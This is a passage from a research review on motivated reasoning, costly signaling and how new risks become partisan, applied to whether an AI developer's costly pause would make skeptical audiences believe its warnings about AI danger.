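The results of his geoengineering experiment are harder to explain by prior beliefs, but they aren't conclusive. A pro-market reader who learns that scientists are considering a technological fix might reasonably conclude that they aren't just campaigning for regulation, and so trust their other findings more.

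In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, the political scientist Vittorio Merola sets an even stricter standard. He argues that a valid test has to manipulate the motive itself, and he thinks nobody has yet done so cleanly.

### News that should teach a reader nothing

One way around the problem is to remove the legitimate reason for distrust and see whether any distrust remains. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) did this by tailoring each message to its recipient's beliefs.

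In June 2018, he asked about 1,000 Americans numerical questions on a range of topics, nine of them politically charged. One question was how many murders and manslaughters there were per million Americans in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency, given that there had been 54 in 2008. The answer was 53. Participants improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus by giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

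Participants then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their own guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News. People who think their guess is equally likely to be too high or too low have no reason to believe one message more than the other, however strong their opinions are, because the guess already reflects those opinions. In the model, everybody's p is one half, so differences in prior belief can't cause differences in trust.

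Participants still trusted messages more when they suited their party, giving them on average about a 62% chance of coming from True News, compared with about 53% for messages that went against it. The gap was wider among strong partisans and was clear on eight of the nine political topics. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. A preregistered replication a year later gave the same main results.

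If participants were cheering for their side instead of stating what they believed, they should have done so in their first guess too, and the message would have given them no reason to go further. But the half who guessed again moved more readily in their own party's direction. Thaler has more trouble ruling out that the second screen made people think longer, and that longer thought led them toward their party's view. He did find that they spent no more time on congenial messages than on uncongenial ones.

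The bias also doesn't seem to be ordinary wishful thinking. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) describes using the same method on questions outside politics, where people did not trust an answer just because it was pleasant. We would expect this result if the motive comes from political loyalty.

This is the best evidence that a political motive can affect whom people trust, but the motive isn't very strong. Congenial messages did better than uncongenial ones by a factor of about 1.45 in odds. If a costly pause had a likelihood ratio of 8, a bias of that size would reduce that ratio to about 5.5, which would still be strong evidence. Thaler argues more generally that people can distort real information only so far, so precise evidence should bring partisans closer together.

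The motive could well be stronger outside an online quiz. Thaler's sources had no party, face or history, and participants' friends weren't watching them answer. His sample also leaned Democratic, with 64% of participants preferring the Democrats and 27% the Republicans.

A British scandal offers some support from outside the laboratory. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied a video about Partygate, the government gatherings held during COVID-19 lockdowns, that was unexpectedly released while a national survey was under way. After the release, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for motivated reasoning when there is clear evidence of serious misconduct and of who is responsible. A developer's warning about future AI systems will rarely come with evidence that clear.

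The political setting may matter as well. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, whose title states its finding, describes experiments with information for and against the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law. The experiments were designed to separate directional motives from the usual confounding factors.

### Does it matter what people learn first?

Thaler's messages were artificial, since readers seldom learn from real news whether the truth is above or below their guess. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) presents a test that works with ordinary political arguments.

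It relies on the fact that, under Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. A rational person should therefore reach the same belief whatever order the information arrives in. A motivated person might not, because someone who already knows that their party supports a measure can dismiss the arguments against it while reading them, whereas someone who learns the party's position afterward has already read the arguments with an open mind.

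In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans evaluated six real ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully make it look Democratic or Republican by choosing which ones to mention. Participants also read a reason to vote for or against the measure, before or after seeing the endorsements.

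People were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for a measure if their own party's politicians seemed to support it than if the other party's did. Seeing a favorable reason rather than an unfavorable one raised that likelihood by only about 5 points. Participants also rated reasons about 10 points higher out of 100 when they agreed with them. Researchers have often taken results like these as signs of motivated reasoning.

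But the order made no detectable difference. If anything, endorsements had a slightly smaller effect when they came first, and the data rule out an extra effect from coming first of more than about 1 point. The participants seem to have used their party's position as information about the measure, without letting it interfere with how they read everything else. This fits Ryan McKay's finding, reported in full in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, that policy details weaken party cues.

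The second experiment did find an effect of motive, though the motive was not partisan. Researchers randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three measures, with no endorsements shown and a bonus for being persuasive. When people learned their side only after reading the background information, those who argued for a measure ended up about 7 points more favorable to it than those who argued against it. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points.

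Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may distort how people handle information more than partisanship does, and that politicians and activists may be more prone to this distortion than ordinary voters. If so, the people most likely to explain away a developer's warning would be those who have to argue about it in public. Their arguments could then reach voters who had no strong motive of their own to dismiss it.

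The first experiment is less damaging to Kahan's theory than it might seem, because Little and Nunnari needed measures that neither party had claimed, and the theory applies most clearly to positions that have already become signs of group membership. Thaler found a motive on subjects that had long divided the parties, such as guns, refugees and climate change. Together, these results suggest that a party label on an unfamiliar measure isn't enough to create a strong motive. That is encouraging for warnings about AI, as long as neither party claims the subject.

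### Are the best reasoners the most biased?

To support the identity explanation, Kahan also claims that the best reasoners are the most polarized. If people rejected evidence because they didn't understand it, those who reason best should disagree least.

His best-known evidence is an experiment with Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic on what they called motivated numeracy. Participants had to interpret a small table of results in which the largest number suggested the wrong answer and only comparing proportions gave the right one. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about the effect of a concealed handgun ban on crime, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Liberals and conservatives with strong number skills were therefore further apart than those with weak skills.

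Even this pattern could come from strong prior beliefs about gun laws, without any wish to protect a group. It makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. A numerate person who glances at the table and sees what she expected will move on and miss the trap. If the first glance surprises her, she will look again and find it.

The pattern has also held up poorly. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 didn't clearly reproduce it. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

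In an earlier paper, *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They then compared people's beliefs after seeing new information with the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would recommend. People who scored higher came closer to the recommended beliefs and showed little sign of being more biased toward their own side.

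These results weaken the claim that skill magnifies bias, though skilled and unskilled people could still be biased to the same degree. They also remove one reason for thinking that a well-informed audience would be the hardest to persuade.

### Distrust that a motive has created

Identity can cause distrust, so the two are not always rival explanations. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) models people who want to hold a particular belief and adjust their other beliefs to make it plausible. For example, someone who wants to think well of a politician may decide that a newspaper criticizing him is biased.

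Thaler found something similar. When his participants revised their guesses, they were more likely to follow a congenial message than an uncongenial one. That difference almost disappeared once he accounted for how much they trusted each message. The motive seems to have changed their beliefs about crime or refugees by changing which messages they trusted.

Asking people in a survey why they reject a warning can't settle whether identity or ordinary distrust is the cause. Those who answer that the company is lying may sincerely believe it, but their distrust may still come from a motive to protect their identity.

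The motive may also have shaped a person's beliefs long before the warning. Someone whose friends have laughed for years at talk of dangerous AI may start out thinking the danger is 10% likely, then respond reasonably to each new piece of evidence. Little and Nunnari note that hardly any experiment could detect such a motive, because the person responds to information exactly as an unbiased person with the same starting belief would. They consider it less of a problem in the long run, since enough evidence would eventually bring people's beliefs together, but a developer that wants a warning heeded within months can't count on that.

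### What proof of honesty would do

The two explanations call for different remedies. If listeners doubt the company's honesty, proof of it, such as a large and visible sacrifice, should help. If they are protecting an identity, a less threatening message or a different messenger might work better.

Suppose the company, before it issues its warning, does something that raises the skeptic's estimate of its honesty from 50% to 90%. In the model, this raises the likelihood ratio of the warning from 2 to 10. The top row of the table shows the result for a skeptic with no motive. In the other rows the skeptic has a motive, which is modeled as Thaler does, as an extra signal that shifts the odds, and is assumed to halve them.

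| Skeptic who starts at 10% | After the warning alone | After the warning and the proof of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Has no motive | 18% | 53% |
| Has a motive but accepts the proof | 10% | 36% |
| Has a motive and explains the proof away | 10% | 10% |

When the warning is the only evidence, the skeptic's motive exactly cancels it. An observer couldn't distinguish this skeptic from one who had no motive but was certain that the company was dishonest, because neither would change their beliefs at all.

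The middle row shows that proof of honesty can still work on someone who is protecting an identity, so identity protection alone isn't a reason to give up on proof. The skeptic in that row ends up less worried than a skeptic without that motive, but the proof multiplies the odds by five for both. Proof fails only when the listener can find an excuse to disregard it. Kunda's account suggests that finding one should get harder as the available excuses become less respectable, and Onishi's results suggest the same.

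Researchers could learn which row describes a real audience by varying how much a company gives up while keeping its warning and its reputation the same. If people believe the warning more as the sacrifice grows, they are responding to proof. If their belief doesn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, since they might think the company is sincere but mistaken. Asking separately about the company's honesty and its competence would help.

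Researchers could also keep the company and its evidence the same and change only the policy proposed with the warning. One group might read that the danger calls for new federal regulation, and another that it calls for stronger protection of American laboratories against foreign spies. People who simply distrust the company should be about equally skeptical in both cases, but those protecting an identity should find the danger more believable when the remedy suits their side. The geoengineering objection applies here too, because readers may infer the company's motives from the policy, so the researchers would need to check that the company seemed equally honest in both versions.

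Changing the messenger does not by itself separate identity from ordinary distrust. People have fair reasons to trust someone who shares their aims, so a like-minded messenger should do better under either explanation. The result would be evidence for identity only if the audience considered both messengers equally honest and expert and still believed the like-minded one more.

Another method is to have people commit in advance to how they would respond to information. Little and Nunnari describe a working paper by Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, who compared how people responded to the same information when it was hypothetical and when it was real. People changed their beliefs less in response to real information, especially when it went against their views. Ordinary distrust can't easily explain that, because doubts about a source should apply to the hypothetical version too. Pollsters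 could ask Americans now how much a year-long pause by a leading developer would change their view of the danger, and ask them again if one happens.

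## Does paying a cost persuade people who distrust the actor?

Paying a cost can persuade people who distrust the actor, but the closest existing test suggests that it persuades them less than it persuades people who were fairly trusting to begin with. That test and most related tests come from international relations research. Governments have an obvious motive to mislead their rivals, so they often try to prove their intentions by doing something expensive, such as mobilizing troops or dismantling weapons.

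### Americans and the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program. It would give up about 98% of its enriched uranium, take about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use and admit inspectors. In return, the other countries would lift many of their economic sanctions. These terms would set back a government in a hurry to build a bomb, so accepting them ought to have been a costly signal of peaceful intentions.

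Theories of costly signaling usually treat the cost as a property of the act itself. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that it also depends on who is judging the act. In their two survey experiments with the American public about the Iran deal, the people most likely to change their beliefs were "those who need reassurance the least". The costly signal therefore pushed Americans further apart.

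The gap between the two groups can widen without backlash if both feel more reassured than before but the trusting group's confidence rises more.

The same act can be strong evidence of good intentions to one observer and weak evidence to another, because they disagree about how much it would hurt a dishonest actor. Suppose one American thinks that a peaceful Iranian government would accept the deal 60% of the time and a government seeking a bomb only 10% of the time. For her, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of peaceful intent. Her neighbor agrees about the peaceful government but thinks that one seeking a bomb would accept 50% of the time, because it could hide some centrifuges and spend the money from sanctions relief. For him, the ratio is 1.2, even though both have read the same terms.

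Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated skepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome information more harshly than welcome information. They focused on people's broad belief systems, not specifically on loyalty to a group, so their results concern a process closely related to identity-protective cognition.

### Would unbiased people have split as well?

Some of this polarization could come from the arithmetic of updating beliefs. Suppose three people all think the deal is three times as likely if Iran is peaceful as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 3).

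| Belief before the deal | Belief afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | +9 points |
| 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 90% | 96% | +6 points |

The gap between the first two people grows from 45 points to 61, although neither is biased and both give the deal the same weight. Someone who is almost certain needs much stronger evidence to move 25 points than someone who is undecided.

But the person who starts at 90% moves least. If the most trusting people in a survey move the most, they must be giving the deal more weight than others do, which the table doesn't explain. They might have good reasons, such as a different reading of Iran's record. Kertzer and colleagues say only that the patterns they found are "consistent with motivated skepticism", and that level of caution seems about right.

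Their results look very different from those of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, whose messages worked about equally well whether or not people knew that their party leader disagreed. The kind of evidence may explain the difference. Those messages gave reasons, but a sacrifice counts as evidence only if observers can infer why the actor made it, and people who distrust the actor will infer a different motive. If that is right, a developer that pauses should also publish the findings that worried it, so that skeptics have something to assess besides the sacrifice.

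### The same peace plan from the other side

Distrust can also affect how people judge an offer they can read for themselves. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had proposed it.

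The second study also found that when the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks, like Arab participants, considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks shared the government's nationality but not its politics, so a domestic opponent can evidently provoke some of the same suspicion as a foreign one.

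It is often reasonable to ask who made an offer. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated contract is fair may learn something from how eager the other side is to sign it. But people are wrong to assume that anything good for an opponent must be bad for them, since some agreements benefit both sides.

In a third study, Maoz and colleagues explored whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think proposed it. Most plans are vague enough to allow this. "Secure borders", for example, could mean a fence or an occupying army.

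The peace-plan experiments apply more directly to a developer that pauses its own work and also calls for regulation than to one that only pauses, because the latter isn't asking anyone to accept terms. A friendly reader may see licenses for the most powerful AI models as a sensible precaution, and a hostile reader as a way to shut out smaller competitors. A large sacrifice by the company might make the hostile reading less plausible. The peace-plan studies can't show whether it would, because they varied who made the offer but not what that side had given up to make it.

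### Hawks who make peace

The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that Nixon, as a lifelong anti-communist, could approach a communist government without looking weak to American voters. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea in a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that hawks do have an advantage at home when they seek reconciliation with a foreign enemy. Voters had more confidence in a reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate.

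Similarly, Republican senators who opposed Trump came to seem less conservative to party activists. Both the senators and the hawks lost some of their old reputation, but that loss was part of what helped the hawks. Losing a label evidently does more harm among activists who value it than among voters in general.

A pause might seem most persuasive if it came from the developer with the most aggressive reputation. A pause by a company known for its caution would be unsurprising, like a peace offer from a dovish leader.

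But the hawk in these experiments was the voters' own leader, which makes him something like an in-group dissenter. To people in the rival country, he is an out-group source with a hostile record. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may have liabilities abroad that offset their advantage at home, because a hawk's past gives foreigners reason to doubt that he really wants peace. Similarly, a developer that has always dismissed warnings of danger might impress its admirers by pausing, while people who dislike the AI industry suspect a hidden motive.

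### Pulling back convinces fewer people than moving forward

A survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans gives another reason to expect that a pause will get little credit. Kim (2021), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that people took it as a credible sign of aggression when another country mobilized a small part of its army, but did not see a troop withdrawal as conciliatory even when it involved a large part. Kim attributes the difference to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

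Some of this caution makes sense. A hostile government can send troops back after withdrawing them, so it might withdraw them to make its rival relax. A peaceful government has much less reason to fake aggression. A withdrawal should therefore have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than a mobilization does, though not necessarily as close as Kim's participants seem to have put it.

People who see AI companies as a threat may treat a pause like a withdrawal of troops and a later resumption like a mobilization. A company that stopped for two months and then started again could have a worse reputation than before the pause. But a pause is good news about the company and bad news about the technology. If people generally give bad news more weight, they may worry more about AI while doubting that the company has become more responsible. Troop movements don't combine good and bad news like this, so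 we can't tell from Kim's experiment which reaction would be stronger.

Scholars of international relations disagree about how far a costly gesture can overcome suspicion. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes one school as holding that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Others reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

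Developers also have to choose the right length for a pause. A two-day pause would prove very little, but a developer that paused long enough to go bankrupt would leave the technology to competitors who may worry about it less.

### Four kinds of signaling cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costs by when the actor incurs them and whether they depend on what the actor does next.

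| | The actor pays regardless of what it does next | The final cost depends on what the actor does next |
|---|---|---|
| The actor pays now | Sunk cost: the money is gone for good | Reducible cost: the actor can offset the payment by following through |
| The actor pays later | Installment cost: payments continue over time | Tied-hands cost: the actor pays only if it backs down |

If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the maintenance is an installment cost. A president who publicly promises to defend the ally ties his hands, because breaking the promise would embarrass him. Building bomb shelters is a reducible cost. The shelters are expensive, but they would make a war less harmful, so a government that has built them can more easily carry out a threat to fight.

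In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings.

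| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Ratings fell slightly, but chance could easily explain that. Perhaps a small payment makes people suspect the actor isn't willing to make a serious one. High costs raised credibility, though the increase for installment costs was too small to distinguish from chance. People may discount payments that lie in the future, or doubt that the actor will keep making them.

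Reducible costs were the only kind that worked even when they were low. But participants read that X would get its whole payment back by going to war, so they may have been responding to X's incentive to fight rather than to what the payment revealed about its determination.

The rows are also hard to compare. The no-cost condition should mean the same thing in every row, but its ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference, which presumably comes from the wording, is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments.

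An earlier study by Quek was less encouraging about sunk costs. In games with real incentives, players with a strong resolve to fight were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying was evidence of their resolve. But opponents were equally likely to back down whether or not a player had paid.

### Which kind of cost is a pause?

On the day a developer announces a pause, it has lost almost nothing. Over the coming weeks, it gives up the revenue and competitive position it would have gained. In Quek's terms, these are installment costs. The developer may also have spent billions on chips and data centers, but that isn't a cost of pausing because it would have spent the money anyway.

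The costs of a pause are also installments that the developer can stop paying, since it can usually resume work whenever it likes. Quek points out that installment costs may need a tied-hands cost alongside them to be credible. Without one, people have little reason to be impressed when the pause begins.

A pause should become stronger evidence the longer it lasts. After ten weeks, the company has already lost ten weeks of progress that it cannot recover. If most people hear about the pause only on its first day, they will miss the stronger evidence.

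How much the company loses by pausing depends on what it recovers when it resumes. Suppose it gives up $100 million in revenue a week for ten weeks. If its customers buy from competitors instead, it loses $1 billion. If most of them wait and 80% of the revenue arrives late, it loses $200 million. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is closer to the truth, so a skeptic can reasonably choose the lower one. The perceived cost of a pause could therefore depend on who is judging it, as it did with the Iran deal. A lost lead is harder to recover than delayed revenue because competitors keep working during the pause, but outsiders will find its value even harder to estimate.

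A developer that recovers some of its costs by resuming has a reason to end the pause early. Country X's reducible costs gave it the opposite incentive, because it got its money back by doing what it had said it would do. Quek briefly mentions an inverse form of reducible cost, which makes following through more expensive and so lowers credibility, but did not test it. The recoverable part of a pause seems to belong in that category.

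A developer could choose costs that are more likely to persuade people. It could tie its hands by signing a contract to pay a large penalty if it resumed before outside inspectors approved. It could also pay for tests and security work that would be useful only if it kept its promise to meet a safety standard before resuming, which would be a reducible cost. Quek's results suggest that even a modest cost of this kind might improve credibility, but they concern threats of war, and people may respond differently to promises of restraint.

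### Judging a rival and judging a technology

The comparison with foreign policy has a more basic limit. Americans judging the Iran deal wanted to know what Iran intended, and a sacrifice can be direct evidence of intentions. People judging a developer's pause want to know whether a technology is dangerous, and a developer can sincerely believe that it is and still be wrong.

Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real, and a developer makes such a large sacrifice that the listener no longer doubts its sincerity. The listener thinks the developer's experts would have an 80% chance of concluding that the danger is real if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, and the listener's belief rises to 31%. A second listener has less faith in the experts and puts those chances at 60% and 40%. The ratio is then 1.5, and this listener's belief rises only to 14%.

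Giving up another billion dollars wouldn't change either result, and someone protecting an identity could still call sincere engineers hysterical. Independent tests of the technology would do more to answer that criticism than a longer pause would.

Americans may be easier to convince of an AI developer's good faith than of Iran's, because many of them use AI companies' products every day, whereas their opinion of Iran was formed over decades of hostility. But believing the developer means worrying more, while believing Iran's signal allowed people to worry less, so people may not welcome the developer's message even if they trust its source.

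### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both how much a source sacrifices and how much its message threatens the audience's identity. Quek varied the sacrifice but used unnamed countries to remove the influence of national identity and reputation. Maoz and colleagues varied who made an offer but not how much that party sacrificed. Kertzer and colleagues came closest by studying how people with different outlooks, such as hawks and doves, respond to a costly signal. But researchers can't randomly assign outlooks, and hawks and doves may differ in other ways that affect their response, such as what they know about Iran.

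A direct test would give four groups the same warning from the same AI company. It would vary whether the company had paused at great expense or given up nothing, and whether the warning came with a policy the participants' party favors or one it opposes.

If the sacrifice raised belief in the danger by 10 points when the policy was welcome but by only 2 points when it was unwelcome, the threat to identity would have removed most of the sacrifice's effect.

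Detecting such a difference would take a large sample. The margin of error for the difference between two effects is twice that for their average, so measuring the difference equally precisely takes four times as many people. With 1,600 participants and answers that typically vary by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points for the average effect of the sacrifice and 5 points for the difference between the two settings. A study of that size could detect a fall in the effect from 10 points to 2, but could not reliably detect a fall from 10 to 7.

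## How does a new risk become a partisan issue?

A new risk probably becomes a partisan issue when people see one side's politicians or activists adopt a position on it. Researchers have good evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence that most partisan divisions over risk began this way. In partisan coding, people come to see a position or a speaker as belonging to one party. In the usual account, people at first know little about the risk or broadly agree about it. Spokespeople for one side then become identified with a position, and ordinary voters sort themselves to match. Studies of nanotechnology, the Zika virus, two vaccines and climate change each cover part of that sequence.

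### Nanotechnology, before anyone took sides

In December 2006, Americans' views on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a tiny scale, barely differed by party. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a survey of 1,500 adults, 81% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Even so, 89% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Among Republicans, 55% thought the benefits were greater, as did 54% of Democrats.

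Another 350 people first read two paragraphs about nanotechnology. One listed possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and the other listed possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Neither mentioned a party, a politician or a campaign group. The table shows average ratings on a four-point scale, where a higher number means more benefit relative to risk.

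| Group | No information | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical people | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The average risk rating barely differed, but the order of the ratings reversed within each pair of opposing groups. After reading about nanotechnology, people who usually worry about industrial risks rated it as riskier, and people who usually don't worry about them rated it as safer.

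These differences are small, and the researchers used lenient statistical tests that checked only for changes in the predicted direction. The result for hierarchical people and egalitarians met a 10% threshold instead of the usual 5%. The gap between white and black participants grew more than any gap in the table, from 0.35 to 0.74, so worldview was not the only thing dividing readers. The 0.74 figure depends on the answers of perhaps 35 black participants who read the information.

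In a companion experiment, the researchers changed which use of nanotechnology they emphasized. When they emphasized consumer goods, individualists given the same balanced information saw more benefit, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. The pattern reversed when they emphasized pollution monitoring. People seem to have judged the unfamiliar technology partly by what it reminded them of.

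Early polls can hide this. Among people who had heard a lot about nanotechnology, 83% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But giving people information did not raise support overall, contrary to what *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that support will grow as the public learns more. Kahan and Rejeski think that people already inclined to like the technology had been the first to read about it.

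They warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified food, but it didn't. Kahan himself wrote in 2017 that no sizable cultural group in the United States was angrily opposed to nanotechnology in consumer products. So people may divide a little over a risk in an experiment without ever fighting over it in public, and something else has to turn that division into a public dispute.

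### Zika, with a cause attached

Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, propose that a new risk becomes partisan through a kind of argument they call a culturally antagonistic meme. It ties the risk to a quarrel about how people should live, and one group uses it to show contempt for another. They tested the idea on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Polls in early 2016 had shown that Americans' knowledge and opinions of Zika did not vary meaningfully with ideology or religion, although advocates were already trying to link the virus to other issues.

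In April and May 2016, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories about Zika. The stories gave the same facts about the virus and the same official advice on sex and pregnancy. One was a plain public health story. Another opened with a fictional environmental group, Save our Planet, warning that global warming could spread Zika. The third opened with another fictional group, Protect America's Borders, blaming illegal immigrants. The table shows how worried two groups of readers were, in standard deviations above or below the average.

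| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Immigration | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The global warming story widened the gap from 0.45 to about 0.75, and the immigration story reversed it. Nothing about the virus itself seems likely to explain the reversal.

The global warming story didn't make egalitarian communitarians, or any other cultural group, more worried than the plain story did. The gap widened only because hierarchical individualists became less worried. An environmental group that used Zika to promote its cause would have lost part of the audience without gaining anyone.

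The two groups already differed by 0.45 after reading the plain story, though, so the experiment doesn't quite start from agreement. Because everyone read a story, the results can't show whether that difference existed beforehand. The researchers also changed the argument and the messenger together, so readers may have reacted to the name Protect America's Borders more than to anything the group said. Some of the skepticism may also be ordinary distrust, since someone who doubts that the planet is warming has no reason to expect warming to spread Zika.

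Kahan and his co-authors doubt that readers were just following a familiar side as a shortcut, because the bias was strongest among those who understood science best. Readers somewhat above average in science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to accept a false claim that Europe had a Zika outbreak when fear of Zika suited their side. For average readers, the difference was about 4 points. But this pattern was barely statistically significant, and similar claims about skilled reasoners have held up poorly in other experiments.

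A left-right political scale detected the effect of the immigration story but not that of the global warming story, so pollsters who compare only Democrats with Republicans might overlook an early division.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) uses the histories of the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines to examine how a dispute develops over months, which a single news story can't show. Both viruses are sexually transmitted and can cause cancer, and the CDC recommended universal vaccination against both. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little controversy. But of the dozens of state legislatures that considered requiring the HPV vaccine in the years after its approval, all but one rejected the idea. During those debates, more than 90% of Americans aged 13 and 14 had been vaccinated against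 hepatitis B.

Kahan and Landrum attribute the difference to how people first heard of each vaccine. Usually, public health boards decide which vaccines schools will require, and parents learn about a new one from their child's pediatrician. Merck, the HPV vaccine's manufacturer, departed from this process in 2006 by seeking fast-track approval, which initially limited the vaccine to girls because only cervical cancer was serious enough to qualify.

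Merck also paid for a national campaign to make the vaccine compulsory by law, working through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Many Americans therefore first heard about the vaccine through political news stories, with headlines such as *Time*'s "Defusing the War over the 'Promiscuity' Vaccine". Merck may have been in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline had a competing vaccine on the way.

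This history is plausible, but the two vaccines differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents could accept that vaccine without thinking about teenage sex. Only the HPV vaccine was initially approved just for girls, and only its manufacturer was lobbying legislatures through a divisive group. On the Cultural Cognition Project blog, Kahan argues that the case against vaccinating children for HPV applied equally to hepatitis B. Even if he is right, comparing two vaccines can't establish whether the lobbying, the girls-only approval or the news coverage did the most to make the HPV vaccine partisan. Rhode Island required the HPV vaccine through the ordinary administrative process in 2015, so the quieter route was possible, but that is weak evidence of what would have happened nationally in 2006.

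The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the political fight divided the public. The control group in the HPV advocate experiment gave its opinions after Merck had ended its lobbying campaign, yet its hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians still differed very little. Perhaps most people had not followed the news closely enough to take sides. If so, legislators were rejecting the mandates before the wider public had divided, which means that a policy can fail on partisan grounds while polls still show broad agreement.

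The controversy may have had lasting effects. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, uptake of HPV vaccines was markedly lower than that of other adolescent vaccines (Vraga, Brady and colleagues, 2023, *A review of HPV and HBV vaccine hesitancy, intention, and uptake*). That could reflect lingering stigma, but most states never required the HPV vaccine, which alone would lower uptake.

### Climate change and the Democrats who warned about it

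Of the four cases, only climate change has decades of polls. Republicans have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s, and *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that they were partly reacting against Democrats.

Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They used software to measure possible causes of skepticism in news coverage, including party cues, and compared changes in coverage with changes in skepticism. Changes in skepticism were associated with cues from party politicians, especially Democrats, including among Republicans. On their interpretation, Republicans heard prominent Democrats warn about the climate and became more skeptical in response, which would be backlash in the strict sense.

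Other things may have changed at the same time. Democrats have most reason to talk about the climate when they are proposing a law, and the law gives Republican voters other reasons to object, such as its cost. Politicians may also follow their voters, with Democrats campaigning on the climate because their supporters already care about it and Republicans avoiding the subject because theirs doubt the science.

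Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment to get better evidence of whether party cues change opinion, using 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Such an experiment can show that cues can move opinion, as Biden's endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine did, but it can't show that cues caused the change over several decades.

The best-known rival explanation blames conservatives and industry for misleading the public. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is little evidence the misinformation meaningfully reached or influenced the public directly. It could still have influenced voters indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians and commentators whose lead voters then followed. In that case the misinformation would have spread through party cues, and both explanations would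 be right.

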